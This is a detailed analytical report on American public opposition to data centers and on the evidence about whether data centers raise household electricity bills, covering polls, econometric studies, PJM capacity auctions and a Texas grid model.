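*The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) analyzed 798 Reddit posts and 102,328 comments about data centers, covering more than a decade up to January 2026. Koyama works for Carollo Engineers, a firm that specializes in water systems. Two people with engineering backgrounds agreed on rules for judging whether a post was for or against data centers and labeled 300 posts by hand. DeepSeek v3.1, an AI language model, then labeled all the posts. Agreement between the two people was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's agreement with them averaged 0.66.

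The model classed 246 posts as opposed, 96 as favorable and 456 as neither. Opposed posts drew 43,946 comments, more than eight times as many as favorable ones. Software then sorted the opposed posts into four groups by meaning:

- Use of scarce resources, mainly water and power: 43%.
- Disputed approvals and secrecy: 34%.
- Political calls to halt construction: 13%.
- Who benefits and who bears the costs: 8%.

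The second group is the most useful result, because Gallup reported no such category and ARI suggested the idea of secret deals to its respondents. The large share for resources is less informative, because the labeling rules counted any post that raised concerns about water, electricity, costs or health as opposed. The software also sorted the model's brief explanations of its labels, not the posts themselves, and those explanations likely repeated the language of the rules.

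The count of favorable posts is even less reliable. When the researchers looked for reasons behind support, they kept only 12 of the 96 posts and excluded the rest because they were mislabeled or had no clear theme. Some posts in the study were about Canada, and Koyama and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users do not represent the affected communities.

The posts with the most votes and comments were about Senator Bernie Sanders' call to pause construction, but the commenters mostly discussed power plants and cooling. The top posts alone would therefore make the objections seem more political than they were.

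Local government meetings attract an even more self-selected group. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that 90% of public comments at hundreds of meetings were negative. That is well above the opposition in any national poll, probably because people who object have more reason to attend.

### The buildings or AI

People may object to a data center as a neighbor, to the AI it runs, or to both. Public First found that people who believe AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centers. They are also more negative about other kinds of development, but the gap is far wider for data centers. Seb Wride, the company's head of research, concluded that developers were facing an argument about how fast to move on AI rather than "ordinary local resistance to a large building." A Milltown Partners survey of 6,872 registered voters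 also found that views of data centers were closely tied to views of AI, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition* (2026).

Comparisons with other buildings support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. In ITIF's poll, Americans opposed a data center in their community but favored a warehouse by 44% to 23%. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes an experiment in which the University of Virginia researchers randomly assigned 809 adults to judge a data center, a warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill within 10 miles of home. People liked the warehouse most and the landfill least, and opposed the data center more than the nuclear plant. They also expected the data center to benefit their town the least, and thought its developers were the most willing to break promises or hurt a community.

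Cole attributes the hostility to anxiety about AI and distrust of institutions, but the experiment does not establish this. Data centers also differ from warehouses in the jobs they provide and the power they use, and people who expect few jobs are objecting to the data center itself. One in three people who judged the warehouse mentioned jobs without prompting, all of them favorably. Only 15% of those who judged the data center did so, and a fifth of them were skeptical.

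The best evidence that AI is not the whole explanation comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which found that opposition rose 12 points between spring and summer while expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI was also stable, at 65% and then 68%. In summer, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users, but the two groups opposed a local data center at similar rates, 64% and 60%. The blogger Andy Masley similarly argues that the backlash seems to be about data centers and what people believe about them, not about job losses, AI safety or the power of technology companies.

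Public First and Annenberg can both be right, because Public First compared different groups of people while Annenberg compared two dates. Suppose 40% of people think AI is harmful, and 75% of them oppose a local data center, compared with 32% of everyone else. Total opposition is then 49%, Annenberg's spring figure. If opposition rises by 12 points in both groups, the total reaches 61%, Annenberg's summer figure. People who think AI is harmful are still 43 points more likely to object, but their share of the population is still 40%, so something else must have caused the rise.

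New beliefs about local effects are a likely cause of the rise in opposition. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reports that between January and July, Public First recorded large increases in the shares of Americans who thought that data centers raise electricity bills and deplete the water supply. Another possibility is that people who already disliked AI began to see data centers as a part of it they could stop, in which case opposition would have risen mostly among them. Annenberg's tables can't show whether it did, because they group people by how much they use AI, not by what they think of it.

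The similar opposition among heavy users and non-users is also weaker evidence than it appears. Non-users were 25 points more likely to expect harm from AI. If that expectation made people 43 points more likely to object, as in the example, non-users should be about 11 points more opposed (0.25 × 43). Annenberg found a gap of 4 points, but with 253 non-users and 483 heavy users, the margin of error on that gap is nearly 10 points, so the true gap could well be 11.

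In practice, people mix the two objections. The center-left think tank Third Way showed discussion groups a clip of the investor Kevin O'Leary and the commentator Tucker Carlson. O'Leary promised 2,000 long-term jobs at an AI campus in Utah, and Carlson asked whether those jobs justified AI's effect on other American workers. According to Third Way's *What's in It for Me*, participants overwhelmingly agreed with Carlson, including many who called themselves liberals or Democrats. They had just heard the argument in the clip, so their agreement does not show how many people would have made it themselves. But it suggests that Gallup's 14% may understate how many opponents have AI in mind, since a complaint about jobs can be partly a complaint about AI.

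### What conditions do to support

ARI asked voters about a proposed data center that would disclose its electricity use, pay for all the electrical infrastructure it needs and go through a public review. On those terms, 58% would let it go ahead and 24% would stop it. Like the NRSC's test, the question bundled several terms, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. ARI also did not ask about the same project without the terms, so there is no way to measure how much they changed support. In ARI's closest comparable question, 29% said that the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits and communities should limit them. That is only slightly more than the 24% who would stop the project even with the conditions.

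The group was promoting a "Data Center Bill of Rights" with similar terms, and its presentation of the results favors that proposal. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) adds the 29% to the 42% who saw benefits but wanted stronger rules, and reports that 71% want "stronger rules or limits". One could as easily add the 42% to the 14% who wanted communities to support construction, and report that 56% think data centers are beneficial.

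When ARI made voters choose, 57% preferred clear rules and 23% a moratorium. Public First instead asked about each policy separately. Route Fifty reported that Americans overwhelmingly supported making data centers pay their full electricity costs and giving residents a binding vote, but that a temporary pause was popular too. Even a permanent statewide ban had 20 points more support than opposition. Many people who prefer rules to a halt would apparently accept either.

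In Climate Power's poll, voters supported data centers that run on clean energy by 25 points and opposed those that run on fossil fuels by 16. But 52% also opposed building data centers anywhere people live, so support for clean-powered data centers in general may not carry over to a particular site. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), also written for Climate Power, describes voters as receptive to local data centers if they use clean energy. Both results suit Climate Power, which wants more wind and solar power.

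People answering questions of this kind have to assume that companies will keep their word, and many doubt they will. The Rainey Center, a think tank that advises on how to win support for data centers, surveyed 1,010 registered voters in May. Only 15% thought the voluntary ratepayer protection pledge was enough, and 61% wanted Congress to make it law, according to the center's *Data Centers* (2026).

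### Whether arguments change minds

The Rainey Center also told voters that many data centers reuse the same cooling water for up to 10 years. 37% said this made them more supportive and 6% said it made them less supportive, which the center presents as a 31-point swing. Its most successful argument was that critics had spread "a lot of lies" and that new data centers recycle water and bring their own power. The center concluded that opposition rests on misinformation that "crumbles when voters get the facts".

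That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. People are poor judges of how much a statement has changed their minds, and many will say "more supportive" because the statement is favorable. Someone who moves from strong to mild opposition counts toward the swing but still opposes data centers. The center measured one attitude directly before and after a series of questions. The share of respondents more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its opportunities rose from 57% to 59%, even though the questions included arguments that AI would create jobs.

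A sounder test would randomly choose half the respondents to read an argument, then ask everyone the same question about support. The difference in support between the halves would be the argument's effect. Change Research's comparison of descriptions with and without the word "AI" followed this logic, though it tested a label rather than an argument. The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports a randomized experiment that recorded opinions before and after to test what kinds of local investment people want from developers.

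*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that draws on work by the blogger Cremieux, reports much smaller effects. It estimates that arguments about costs and benefits increase support by a few percent, and infers that costs and benefits were never people's true objection. But the essay also notes that people don't believe the arguments, which could explain the small gain even if their stated objections are sincere. Someone who worries about water has no reason to change sides because a company they distrust makes a promise.

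## Electricity bills: what statistical studies of past prices show

The complaint that data centers raise electricity bills is easier to check than most, because utilities report their sales and revenue to the federal government every year. Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found in *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (2025) that average US electricity prices rose 23% from 2019 to 2024, about as fast as inflation. Several groups of economists have tried to estimate how much data centers contributed. Some conclude that data centers lowered household prices and others that they raised them, but nearly all the estimated effects are much smaller than 23%.

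### How a bill is made up

A household's bill pays for generating electricity, for the high-voltage transmission lines that carry it long distances, and for the local distribution network of poles, wires and transformers. It also covers other charges, such as taxes, storm repairs and state renewable energy programs. Fuel costs rise and fall with the amount of electricity people use. Many other costs are fixed, since a utility has to pay for a power line however much electricity the line carries.

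Most Americans buy power from investor-owned utilities. State commissions set these companies' rates in proceedings called rate cases, while city-owned and cooperative utilities generally set their own. A commission adds up the utility's approved costs, including a permitted profit on its investments, and divides the total among households, businesses and industry. It then sets each group's rates to recover that group's share, based on how much electricity the group is expected to buy. In states such as Ohio that have restructured their markets so that generators compete, the generation part of the bill depends on the wholesale prices that utilities and retailers pay generators.

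Utilities have traditionally spread the cost of expanding the grid over all their customers because wider access to electricity served the public, according to the Harvard legal scholar Ari Peskoe in Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025). Critics object to spreading costs this way when the expansion serves technology companies. A research brief from Florida State University (2026) gives the example of a data center that requires a $500 million transmission upgrade, which other ratepayers help to fund. But the data center also pays rates, which can cover costs that other customers would otherwise bear.

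A simple example shows how a new data center can raise or lower electricity rates. Suppose a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. It has fixed costs of $600 million and pays another 4 cents for each kWh it generates or buys, so its total cost is $1 billion and its average rate is 10 cents per kWh. Then a data center opens that uses 1 billion kWh a year, a steady draw of about 114 megawatts.

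| Situation | Total cost ($ million) | Sales (billion kWh) | Average rate (cents per kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | 1,000 | 10 | 10.00 |
| The grid has room to spare | 1,040 | 11 | 9.45 |
| Room to spare, but all power now costs 4.5 cents | 1,095 | 11 | 9.95 |
| New plants and lines add $120 million a year | 1,160 | 11 | 10.55 |

When the grid has spare capacity, the rate falls because the utility now spreads its fixed costs over 11 billion kWh. If the extra demand forces grid operators to run more expensive power plants, everyone's power costs more and most of the saving disappears. In general, a new customer raises the average rate if each kWh it uses adds more to the utility's costs than the old average, here 10 cents.

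Wholesale prices can rise while average retail rates fall. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, used a model of the grid to estimate that existing data centers had raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6%. It described the effect on fixed costs per unit as ambiguous.

The average rate can also differ from what households pay. If the grid had spare capacity and the data center negotiated a rate of 5 cents per kWh, the data center would pay $50 million and the other customers would pay the remaining $990 million, or 9.9 cents per kWh. The average rate would fall by about 5%, but the other customers' rate would fall by only 1%. If the grid needed the new plants and lines, the same deal would raise their rate to 11.1 cents.

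### Prices in states where demand grew

Wiser and colleagues, most of them at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, compared price changes across 48 states with eight possible causes. From 2019 to 2024, inflation-adjusted prices fell in 31 states and rose in 17, mainly on the West Coast and in the Northeast. California had by far the largest increase, 6.2 cents per kWh, mostly because of wildfire costs. Rooftop solar was also associated with higher prices, because utilities sold less power to households with panels but still had most of the same fixed costs.

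Electricity prices tended to rise less, or fall more, in states where electricity use grew more. When one state's use grew 10% more than another's, its price change was about 0.6 cents per kWh lower, with a standard error of 0.1 cents. Wiser and colleagues think this is because much recent spending went on replacing old wires, which utilities would have had to do anyway. But the effect on residential prices alone was smaller and not statistically significant. Wiser and colleagues suggest that the way regulators divide costs has tended to benefit large business customers.

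These results cover all electricity use and do not separate out data centers. They may also partly reflect customers using less when prices rise. Wiser and colleagues consider this a small problem because other research finds that people change their use little in response to price, at least over a few years.

Comparing states by number of data centers has another weakness, because companies choose where to build. If they prefer states where they expect power to stay cheap, those states will have small price increases even if data centers push prices up. The bias could also go the other way. Companies want a quick connection to the grid, and utilities that can provide one may have spent heavily on their networks and charge more as a result. In Virginia, where data centers use more than 20% of the electricity, rates rose by an average amount, but that doesn't show how much they would have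 risen without the data centers.

### Highways and data centers

In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) tried to solve this problem with an instrument, a factor that affects where companies put data centers but should not directly affect electricity prices. They used the length of interstate highway the federal government planned for each state in 1947. Data centers need fast fiber-optic connections, and telecom companies often laid their cables along interstates. Planners in 1947 could not have taken today's electricity prices into account.

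They used annual data on 48 states from 2015 to 2024, a period in which companies added 21.3 gigawatts of data center capacity, excluding cryptocurrency mining. Their main equation has this form:

log(household revenue) = *a* × log(household sales) + *b* × asinh(data center capacity) + *c* × log(population) + *d* × log(GDP) + year and region effects

Revenue is what utilities collect from households. Because the equation holds household sales constant, any change in revenue is a change in the average price, so *b* measures how prices respond to data centers. "Asinh" is the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves much like a logarithm but also works for states with no capacity. Watten and colleagues first predicted each state's capacity from its planned highways and the other factors, then used the prediction in place of actual capacity. This should remove the effect of companies placing capacity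 in a state because of its electricity prices.

Without the instrument, a comparison of states in the same region gives a *b* of −0.001, which is close to zero. With it, *b* is −0.035, so a 10% rise in capacity lowers residential rates by about 0.35%, which Watten and colleagues round to 0.4%. They calculate that data centers lowered the average residential customer's rates by 6% from 2019 to 2024.

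For that calculation they write that the average customer lived in a state where capacity grew 160%. The figure is not an ordinary percentage. It comes from an average increase of 1.6 in asinh(capacity), where

asinh(*x*) = ln(*x* + √(*x*² + 1)), which is close to ln(2*x*) when *x* is large.

An increase of 1.6 in log capacity means that capacity grew about fivefold (*e*^1.6), or by nearly 400%. Total US capacity in the paper's data grew only 3.5 times, but the average across states is probably higher because states that began with very little grew by large multiples. The 6% fall in prices follows from the 1.6, since 1.6 × 0.035 is 0.056, but true growth of 160% would imply a fall of only about 3% (ln 2.6 × 0.035). The paper uses a similar shortcut when it states that doubling capacity lowers prices by 3.5%. The correct figure is about 2.4% (ln 2 × 0.035).

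Percentage growth also looks faster in the study than it would for all the data centers in a state, because the study counts only capacity that companies added from 2015 on and so starts from a low base. For states that start from zero, the size of the change depends on the unit of measurement. A state that goes from nothing to 10 megawatts moves by 9.9 units on the asinh scale if researchers measure capacity in kilowatts, as Watten and colleagues did, but by 3.0 units if they measure it in megawatts.

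More seriously, the 6% figure applies an estimate for 2015 to 2024 to growth from 2019 to 2024. When Watten and colleagues limited the sample to the later years, *b* was −0.017, about half as large. Multiplying that by 1.6 gives a fall of a little under 3%. This figure is rough because the shorter version counts capacity from 2019 and growth measured that way may differ, but it is probably a better guide to the period.

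### How well the highway study holds up

An instrument must predict data center capacity well. The F statistic measures how strongly it does so after accounting for the other factors in the equation. Economists often consider an instrument weak if the value is under 10, and here it is 7.9. A weak instrument can produce misleading estimates and margins of error, so Watten and colleagues also calculated a range with the Anderson-Rubin method, which stays valid when the instrument is weak. Treating a doubling as 100%, they put the price effect of doubling capacity between −12.1% and −1.4%. This range excludes a price increase, but the size of the fall is very uncertain. The instrument is stronger in the shorter sample, where the F statistic is 21.6.

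The published results allow a further check. With one instrument, *b* is the link between highways and prices divided by the link between highways and capacity. For all ten years, the highway-to-capacity link is 1.30, so the highway-to-price link must be about −0.045 (−0.035 × 1.30). For 2019 to 2024, the figures are 3.02 and −0.051. The price link is almost the same in both samples, although the capacity link is more than twice as strong in the later one. If highways affected prices only through data centers, the price link should also have been considerably stronger in the later sample. This suggests that highways may go with cheap power for some other reason, though the comparison is inexact because the starting years for capacity differ.

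Watten and colleagues argue that highways could otherwise affect electricity prices only through population and economic activity, and they control for both. EPRI's *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), a public summary of the study, repeats the argument. But a state's land area could also link highways to prices. Of two states with equal populations, the one with more planned highway is probably larger, which could affect the cost of its power lines or the land available for wind farms. Highways may also have affected which industries a state attracted, even if the size of its economy stayed the same.

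These differences matter because the highway plan never changes, so the method can only compare price levels between states in the same region, not follow one state over time. A state that has had cheap power since before the first data center could make data centers appear to lower prices. One test would be whether highway length already predicted low prices in, say, 1995. The design also gets very little information from California, Florida, New York and Texas, because each is its own region and has no other state to be compared with. Watten and colleagues did get similar results when they left out California or the year 2020, or accounted for new power plants.

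The study provides little evidence on effects that cross state lines. Wholesale markets often cover several states, so a data center in Virginia could raise costs in Ohio. Watten and colleagues tried to measure the effect on neighboring states, but the F statistic was only 0.7, too low to support any conclusion. They also excluded national effects, such as higher natural gas prices, which they expect were small because data centers accounted for about 2% of US gas use in 2024.

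Two of the three authors, Watten and Blanford, work for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a power industry research body. Utilities benefit when they sell more electricity, so the industry would welcome evidence that growth lowers rates. Industry money also supported two reviews with fairly reassuring conclusions. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, funded *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) by E3, a consulting firm that describes its report as independent. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, 2026), from Columbia University, acknowledges support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. These ties are a reason to examine the methods closely. The price data in the highway study come from public federal records, so other researchers can check them.

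Watten and colleagues warn that the effect could reverse. Their theory assumes that the industry can keep building at reasonable cost, but manufacturers have a backlog of orders for gas turbines, transformers are hard to get, tariffs have made solar panels more expensive, and the federal government has held up approvals for wind and solar projects. Utilities might also build for data centers that never arrive, leaving the remaining customers to pay for the unused equipment. The data end in 2024, before much of the AI building boom and before most bills reflected recent increases in capacity prices, the payments that keep power plants available.

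### Studies that found increases

*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied utilities from 2010 to 2024 and reached the opposite conclusion from Watten and colleagues. When a data center opened, average rates rose by 2.7% and residential rates by 2.1%. The average increase was 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, and increases were larger in restructured markets like Ohio's. Utilities also invested more, and regulators allowed them to earn a profit on more equipment, which could explain the higher rates.

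Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt, economists at the University of Southern California, found a smaller increase. Doubling the data center capacity in a utility's territory was associated with 0.62% higher residential prices, or less than $1 a month for a typical household, according to NCEA's summary, *Rising Electricity Rates*. The increase appeared mainly at cooperatives and city-owned utilities, with no significant effect at investor-owned ones, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Meeks and colleagues. Hiatt co-wrote the summary for NCEA, a think tank that blames wind and solar power for rising rates. The summary acknowledges that the retail figures are associations and that other changes in fast-growing areas could have raised prices.

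Local comparisons have produced weaker results. Researchers at Rutgers University compared ZIP codes with and without data centers. When they matched places with similar bills before a data center opened, they found that bills rose by about $0.90 a month, which was not statistically significant (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026). A utility usually charges the same rates across a wide area, so customers in the comparison ZIP codes may have been paying for the same data center, which would hide an increase.

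Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers* describes research by Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng, who compared changes in electricity prices in counties that got data centers with changes elsewhere. They estimated that residential rates rose 3.6% in counties that share a utility with few others, where a local effect should be easiest to detect.

*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) challenges the highway study most directly. It found that electricity prices rose more between 1995 and 2020 in counties whose data centers grew more. Like the highway study, it used the geography of fiber-optic cables as an instrument. It combined each county's distance from a long-haul fiber connection with the growth of data centers in China, which local conditions in the US should not affect. It also used a second instrument, based on where college-educated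 city residents lived in 1980.

In a revised version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced these instruments with measures of where companies could historically lay and connect fiber cheaply. They reported that the price increases emerged later than other local effects. They also checked that the new instrument did not systematically predict county outcomes before the modern data center expansion. This check makes their design more convincing on this point than the highway plan, but their price data end before the AI boom.

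| Study | What it compared | Period | Change in electricity prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | States | 2015–2024 | Residential: down about 0.4% for 10% more capacity |
| Wiser and colleagues | States, by total electricity use | 2019–2024 | All customers: down 0.6 cents per kWh for 10% more use; residential: not significant |
| Meeks and colleagues | Utilities | 2010–2024 | Residential: up 2.1% when a data center opens |
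| Ryu and Hiatt | Utilities | 2015–2025 | Residential: up 0.62% for a doubling of capacity |
| Alvarez and colleagues | Counties | 1995–2020 | All customers: up |

Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between places. Meeks and colleagues found smaller price increases where utilities made better use of their equipment, as the argument about fixed costs predicts. A data center that fills idle capacity lowers the average rate, while one that requires new plants and lines can raise it. State averages combine both cases, so they can fall even when customers of one utility pay more.

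When a data center uses power also affects this balance, because utilities build for the busiest hours of the year. *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (Knittel, Senga and Wang, 2025) simulates what would happen if data centers moved some of their computing to quieter hours. Because it models possible future grids, it cannot show what data centers did to past bills. According to MIT Climate Policy Center's *Data Centers and the Grid* (2026), the simulation covers the Mid-Atlantic, Texas and the western states, and is based on data centers typically running at about 80% of capacity, which leaves them room to shift work.

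Flexible data centers lowered the cost of the power system in every scenario, though they sometimes increased emissions because coal or gas plants ran more. They would have to move more than 20% of their consumption, and in some cases closer to 50%, according to MIT's *How data centers can better manage energy use*. Companies with expensive AI chips may not want to leave them idle for that long.

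### What people believe about their bills

In ARI's July poll, 77% of voters were concerned that data centers would raise electricity bills. According to NCEA, the share of respondents in Heatmap's polls who blamed data centers for higher electricity prices rose from 28% in summer 2025 to 53% by early summer 2026.

The belief that data centers drove up household electricity bills is mostly wrong for price increases up to 2024. If a household's bill was $150 a month in 2024 and had risen in line with the national average price, about $28 of it was due to increases since 2019. The residential effect that Meeks and colleagues found would account for about $3 of that, and only where a data center had opened. Wildfires, storms, gas prices and the replacement of old equipment are much better documented causes. It is less clear that data centers lowered household bills, because the best evidence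 for that depends on a doubtful instrumental variable, and studies of individual utilities suggest that data centers raised bills.

The concern about future bills is more reasonable. Residential rates rose 6% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates*. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, the review from Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, attributes that year's faster rise in average electricity prices to causes that varied by region, not to growing demand alone. Ohio is in one of the regions where demand is hardest to dismiss as a cause. PJM, which runs the grid and wholesale market there and in neighboring states, was the exception in a Lawrence Berkeley study of growth in demand and rates, according to E3. Wiser and colleagues also pointed to the mid-Atlantic as proof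 that a surge in demand can raise retail prices quickly, with large effects on bills from 2025.

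## Electricity bills: auction prices, grid models and who is made to pay

The price of electricity supply rose by 10% to 35% for many Ohioans in June 2025, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Quick Facts*. That month a new capacity price took effect in PJM, more than nine times the old one. Most studies of past rates use data that end in 2024, so evidence on how data centers have affected bills since then comes mainly from auction records and grid models. Both suggest that data centers raise household bills where power is scarce, though by much less than some campaigners claim.

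### How PJM's capacity auction works

Some power plants run only on the hottest and coldest days and can't cover their costs by selling electricity alone. PJM therefore pays plants to be available and sets the payment by auction, as Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues explain in *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. PJM forecasts the highest demand in a year that starts in June and adds a reserve, so that the grid should run short no more than about once in ten years. Plant owners then offer capacity at a price. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough, and pays every accepted plant the same price, normally the price of the most expensive offer it accepted. The utilities and retailers that supply customers pay the total and pass it on in bills.

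Because everyone pays the same price, a small increase in demand can be very expensive. Suppose a region needs 98,000 megawatts (MW) of capacity, and plants offer exactly that much for $50 per MW per day. Another 5,000 MW is available, but only at $300. Without data centers, the price is $50 and a year's capacity costs $1.8 billion. If data centers add 5,000 MW to the region's needs, the price rises to $300 for all 103,000 MW, for a total of $11.3 billion. The data centers pay about $0.5 billion of this, and everyone else pays $10.7 billion, six times as much as before for the same capacity. PJM's actual rules soften the effect a little, because it buys less capacity when the price is high.

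High prices should attract new plants, which would bring prices down. PJM normally holds each auction three years ahead to give developers time to build. But the auction for 2025/26 slipped from May 2022 to July 2024 while federal regulators considered new market rules, according to PJM's *Tighter Supply/Demand Balance Drives Higher Pricing Across the Region*. That left developers less than a year before the capacity was due. Lahvis and colleagues also blame slow permits, equipment shortages and a price that PJM guarantees for only one year, which is a weak basis for financing a power plant.

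The table takes its prices, costs and reserves from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column shows the cost that PJM's market monitor attributes to data centers.

| Year from June | Price per MW-day | Total cost | Reserve: target and actual | Attributed to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 17.7%, 20.4% | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 17.8%, 18.5% | $9.3 billion (63%) |
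| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.6%, 18.9% | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 20.0%, 14.9% | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 20.0%, 14.7% | $6.3 billion (38%) |

PJM announced the 2028/29 auction results on 14 July 2026, five weeks before the date on the NRSC's memo. It bought 6,831 MW less than it needed to meet its reliability standard, and only 525 MW came from new or upgraded plants. The price reached a cap that came from an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, according to Utility Dive. In PJM's simulation without the cap, the price was $554.72 and the total cost was $13.3 billion higher.

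Customers will not pay the full $16.4 billion at these prices, because some suppliers own power plants or have contracts that protect them from the auction price (PJM, 2026). At a price of $325, a household with no such protection would pay about $24 a month if it uses 1,000 kWh a month and draws twice its average of 1.37 kilowatts when the grid is busiest. This assumes that PJM buys about 0.9 MW of capacity for each MW of peak demand, as it did in July.

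### How much of the cost data centers caused

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates data centers' share of auction costs with what it calls a sensitivity analysis. It recalculates an auction's cost using the same power plant offers but removing existing and expected data centers from the demand forecast, then attributes the difference from the actual cost to data centers. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that this came to $6.3 billion in the July auction and $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total, over the last four auctions. S&P Global (2026) gives $9.33 billion for the first of the four, and Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid's Power Cost* (2026) gives $23.1 billion for the first three together. Subtracting the $9.33 billion and the $6.5 billion in Bloomberg's title leaves about $7.3 billion for the 2026/27 auction.

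The fall in the share since the first auction doesn't mean data centers matter less, because extra demand cannot raise the price once it reaches the cap. The monitor had expected data centers' effect to grow sharply in the 2028/29 auction because the cap was due to expire, but PJM extended it.

The monitor's figures also include a large increase that data centers don't explain. Without them, the July auction would still have cost about $10.1 billion, more than four times the total for 2024/25. Part of that increase may come from a price floor of about $175 that PJM introduced with the cap, if the monitor kept the floor in its calculation. The territory of the Virginia utility Dominion also joined the auction in 2025/26, which would have raised the total anyway.

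This method can also attribute the same price increase in full to two different causes. Suppose that in the earlier example, plants first offer 103,000 MW at $50, then 5,000 MW of those plants close and data centers add 5,000 MW of demand. The price would have stayed at $50 if either the data centers had not been added or the plants had stayed open. The method would attribute the whole increase to data centers, but a similar calculation would attribute all of it to the closures. Something close to this happened in PJM, where, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, demand grew while old plants closed and new ones were slow to arrive. The monitor's figure is a fair estimate of what customers would have saved without data centers, but it doesn't rule out other causes of the same increase.

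Several critics blame PJM's rules. *PJM delays capacity auction amid market price controversy* (Morehouse, 2024) reports that environmental groups complained to federal regulators after the first price jump, saying PJM could have avoided it. *The capacity market crisis is a design problem* (Greene and Willey, 2026) argues that PJM came to depend too much on short-term prices. *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that errors in the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells its own energy model to clients, and it depends on how accurately the company reconstructed PJM's model.

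PJM's shortage would have been much smaller without data centers. The market's rules determine how expensive a shortage is, so better rules might well have produced a smaller price increase. Lahvis and colleagues criticize the market's design but still call data centers the main cause of the current risk to supply.

Capacity is also only one part of the wholesale cost of power. PJM's total wholesale costs rose 46% to $56.7 billion in the first part of 2026, and data center load made up 9% of them, as Howland reported in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (2026). Wholesale costs are only part of a household's bill, so 38% of capacity costs is a much smaller share of that bill.

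### The emergency purchase of power

After failing to buy enough capacity in two auctions, PJM planned a one-time emergency purchase, the Reliability Backstop Procurement. It wanted to take offers from 30 September to 21 October 2026 and sign contracts of up to 15 years, long enough to finance new plants. On 29 September the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets, delayed the plan. PJM says FERC "largely accepted" the proposal but suspended it for five months. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) describes a partial approval, with the commission's doubts mainly about who would pay.

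PJM filed a revised plan on 29 October. It would now take offers from 1 to 28 March 2027, publish the results on 10 May, and pay no more than $555 per MW-day on average, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). That limit is 71% above the price in the July auction and almost the same as the price PJM simulated without a cap.

The original target was about 6,800 MW, the shortfall from July. But utilities have since lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think the purchase could be as small as 630 MW, as Howland reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). Customers will still pay the July price, even if the analysts are right and more than 90% of the shortage was demand that utilities no longer expect by 2028/29.

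Some utilities appear to have already bought capacity for data centers that never came. Four utilities owned by American Electric Power (AEP), none of them in Ohio, asked FERC to let them resell up to 750 MW. The market monitor and a group of power producers told FERC that this was the apparent reason for the request, according to Utility Dive.

### A model of Texas in 2030

Texas has no capacity auction, so a shortage there raises the wholesale price of electricity directly. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, November 2026) estimates the effects of building all 371 data centers on its list of Texas projects, which would have a combined capacity of 38.9 gigawatts (GW) by 2030.

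The researchers placed each project at its reported location and assumed it would run at about 90% of capacity. They then used a computer model to find the cheapest mix of new power plants, batteries and transmission lines to serve the data centers, and to calculate wholesale prices at three-hour intervals from May to October. They repeated this with the weather of five years. They used a second, more detailed model of the grid to estimate which existing lines and transformers would need reinforcement.

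Under 2023 weather conditions, data centers raised the average wholesale price from $26.43 to $37.67 per megawatt-hour, or by 1.12 cents per kWh. Reinforcing the grid cost $32.4 billion, equivalent to $2.7 billion a year. Data centers paid about $0.8 billion of the annual cost, and a typical household's share of the rest came to 0.52 cents per kWh. The total increase was 1.64 cents per kWh, 68% of it from wholesale prices and the rest from transmission.

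| Case | Increase (cents per kWh) | Monthly cost at 1,000 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| New gas plants allowed beside data centers | 0.92 | $9.20 |
| Main case, 2023 weather | 1.64 | $16.40 |
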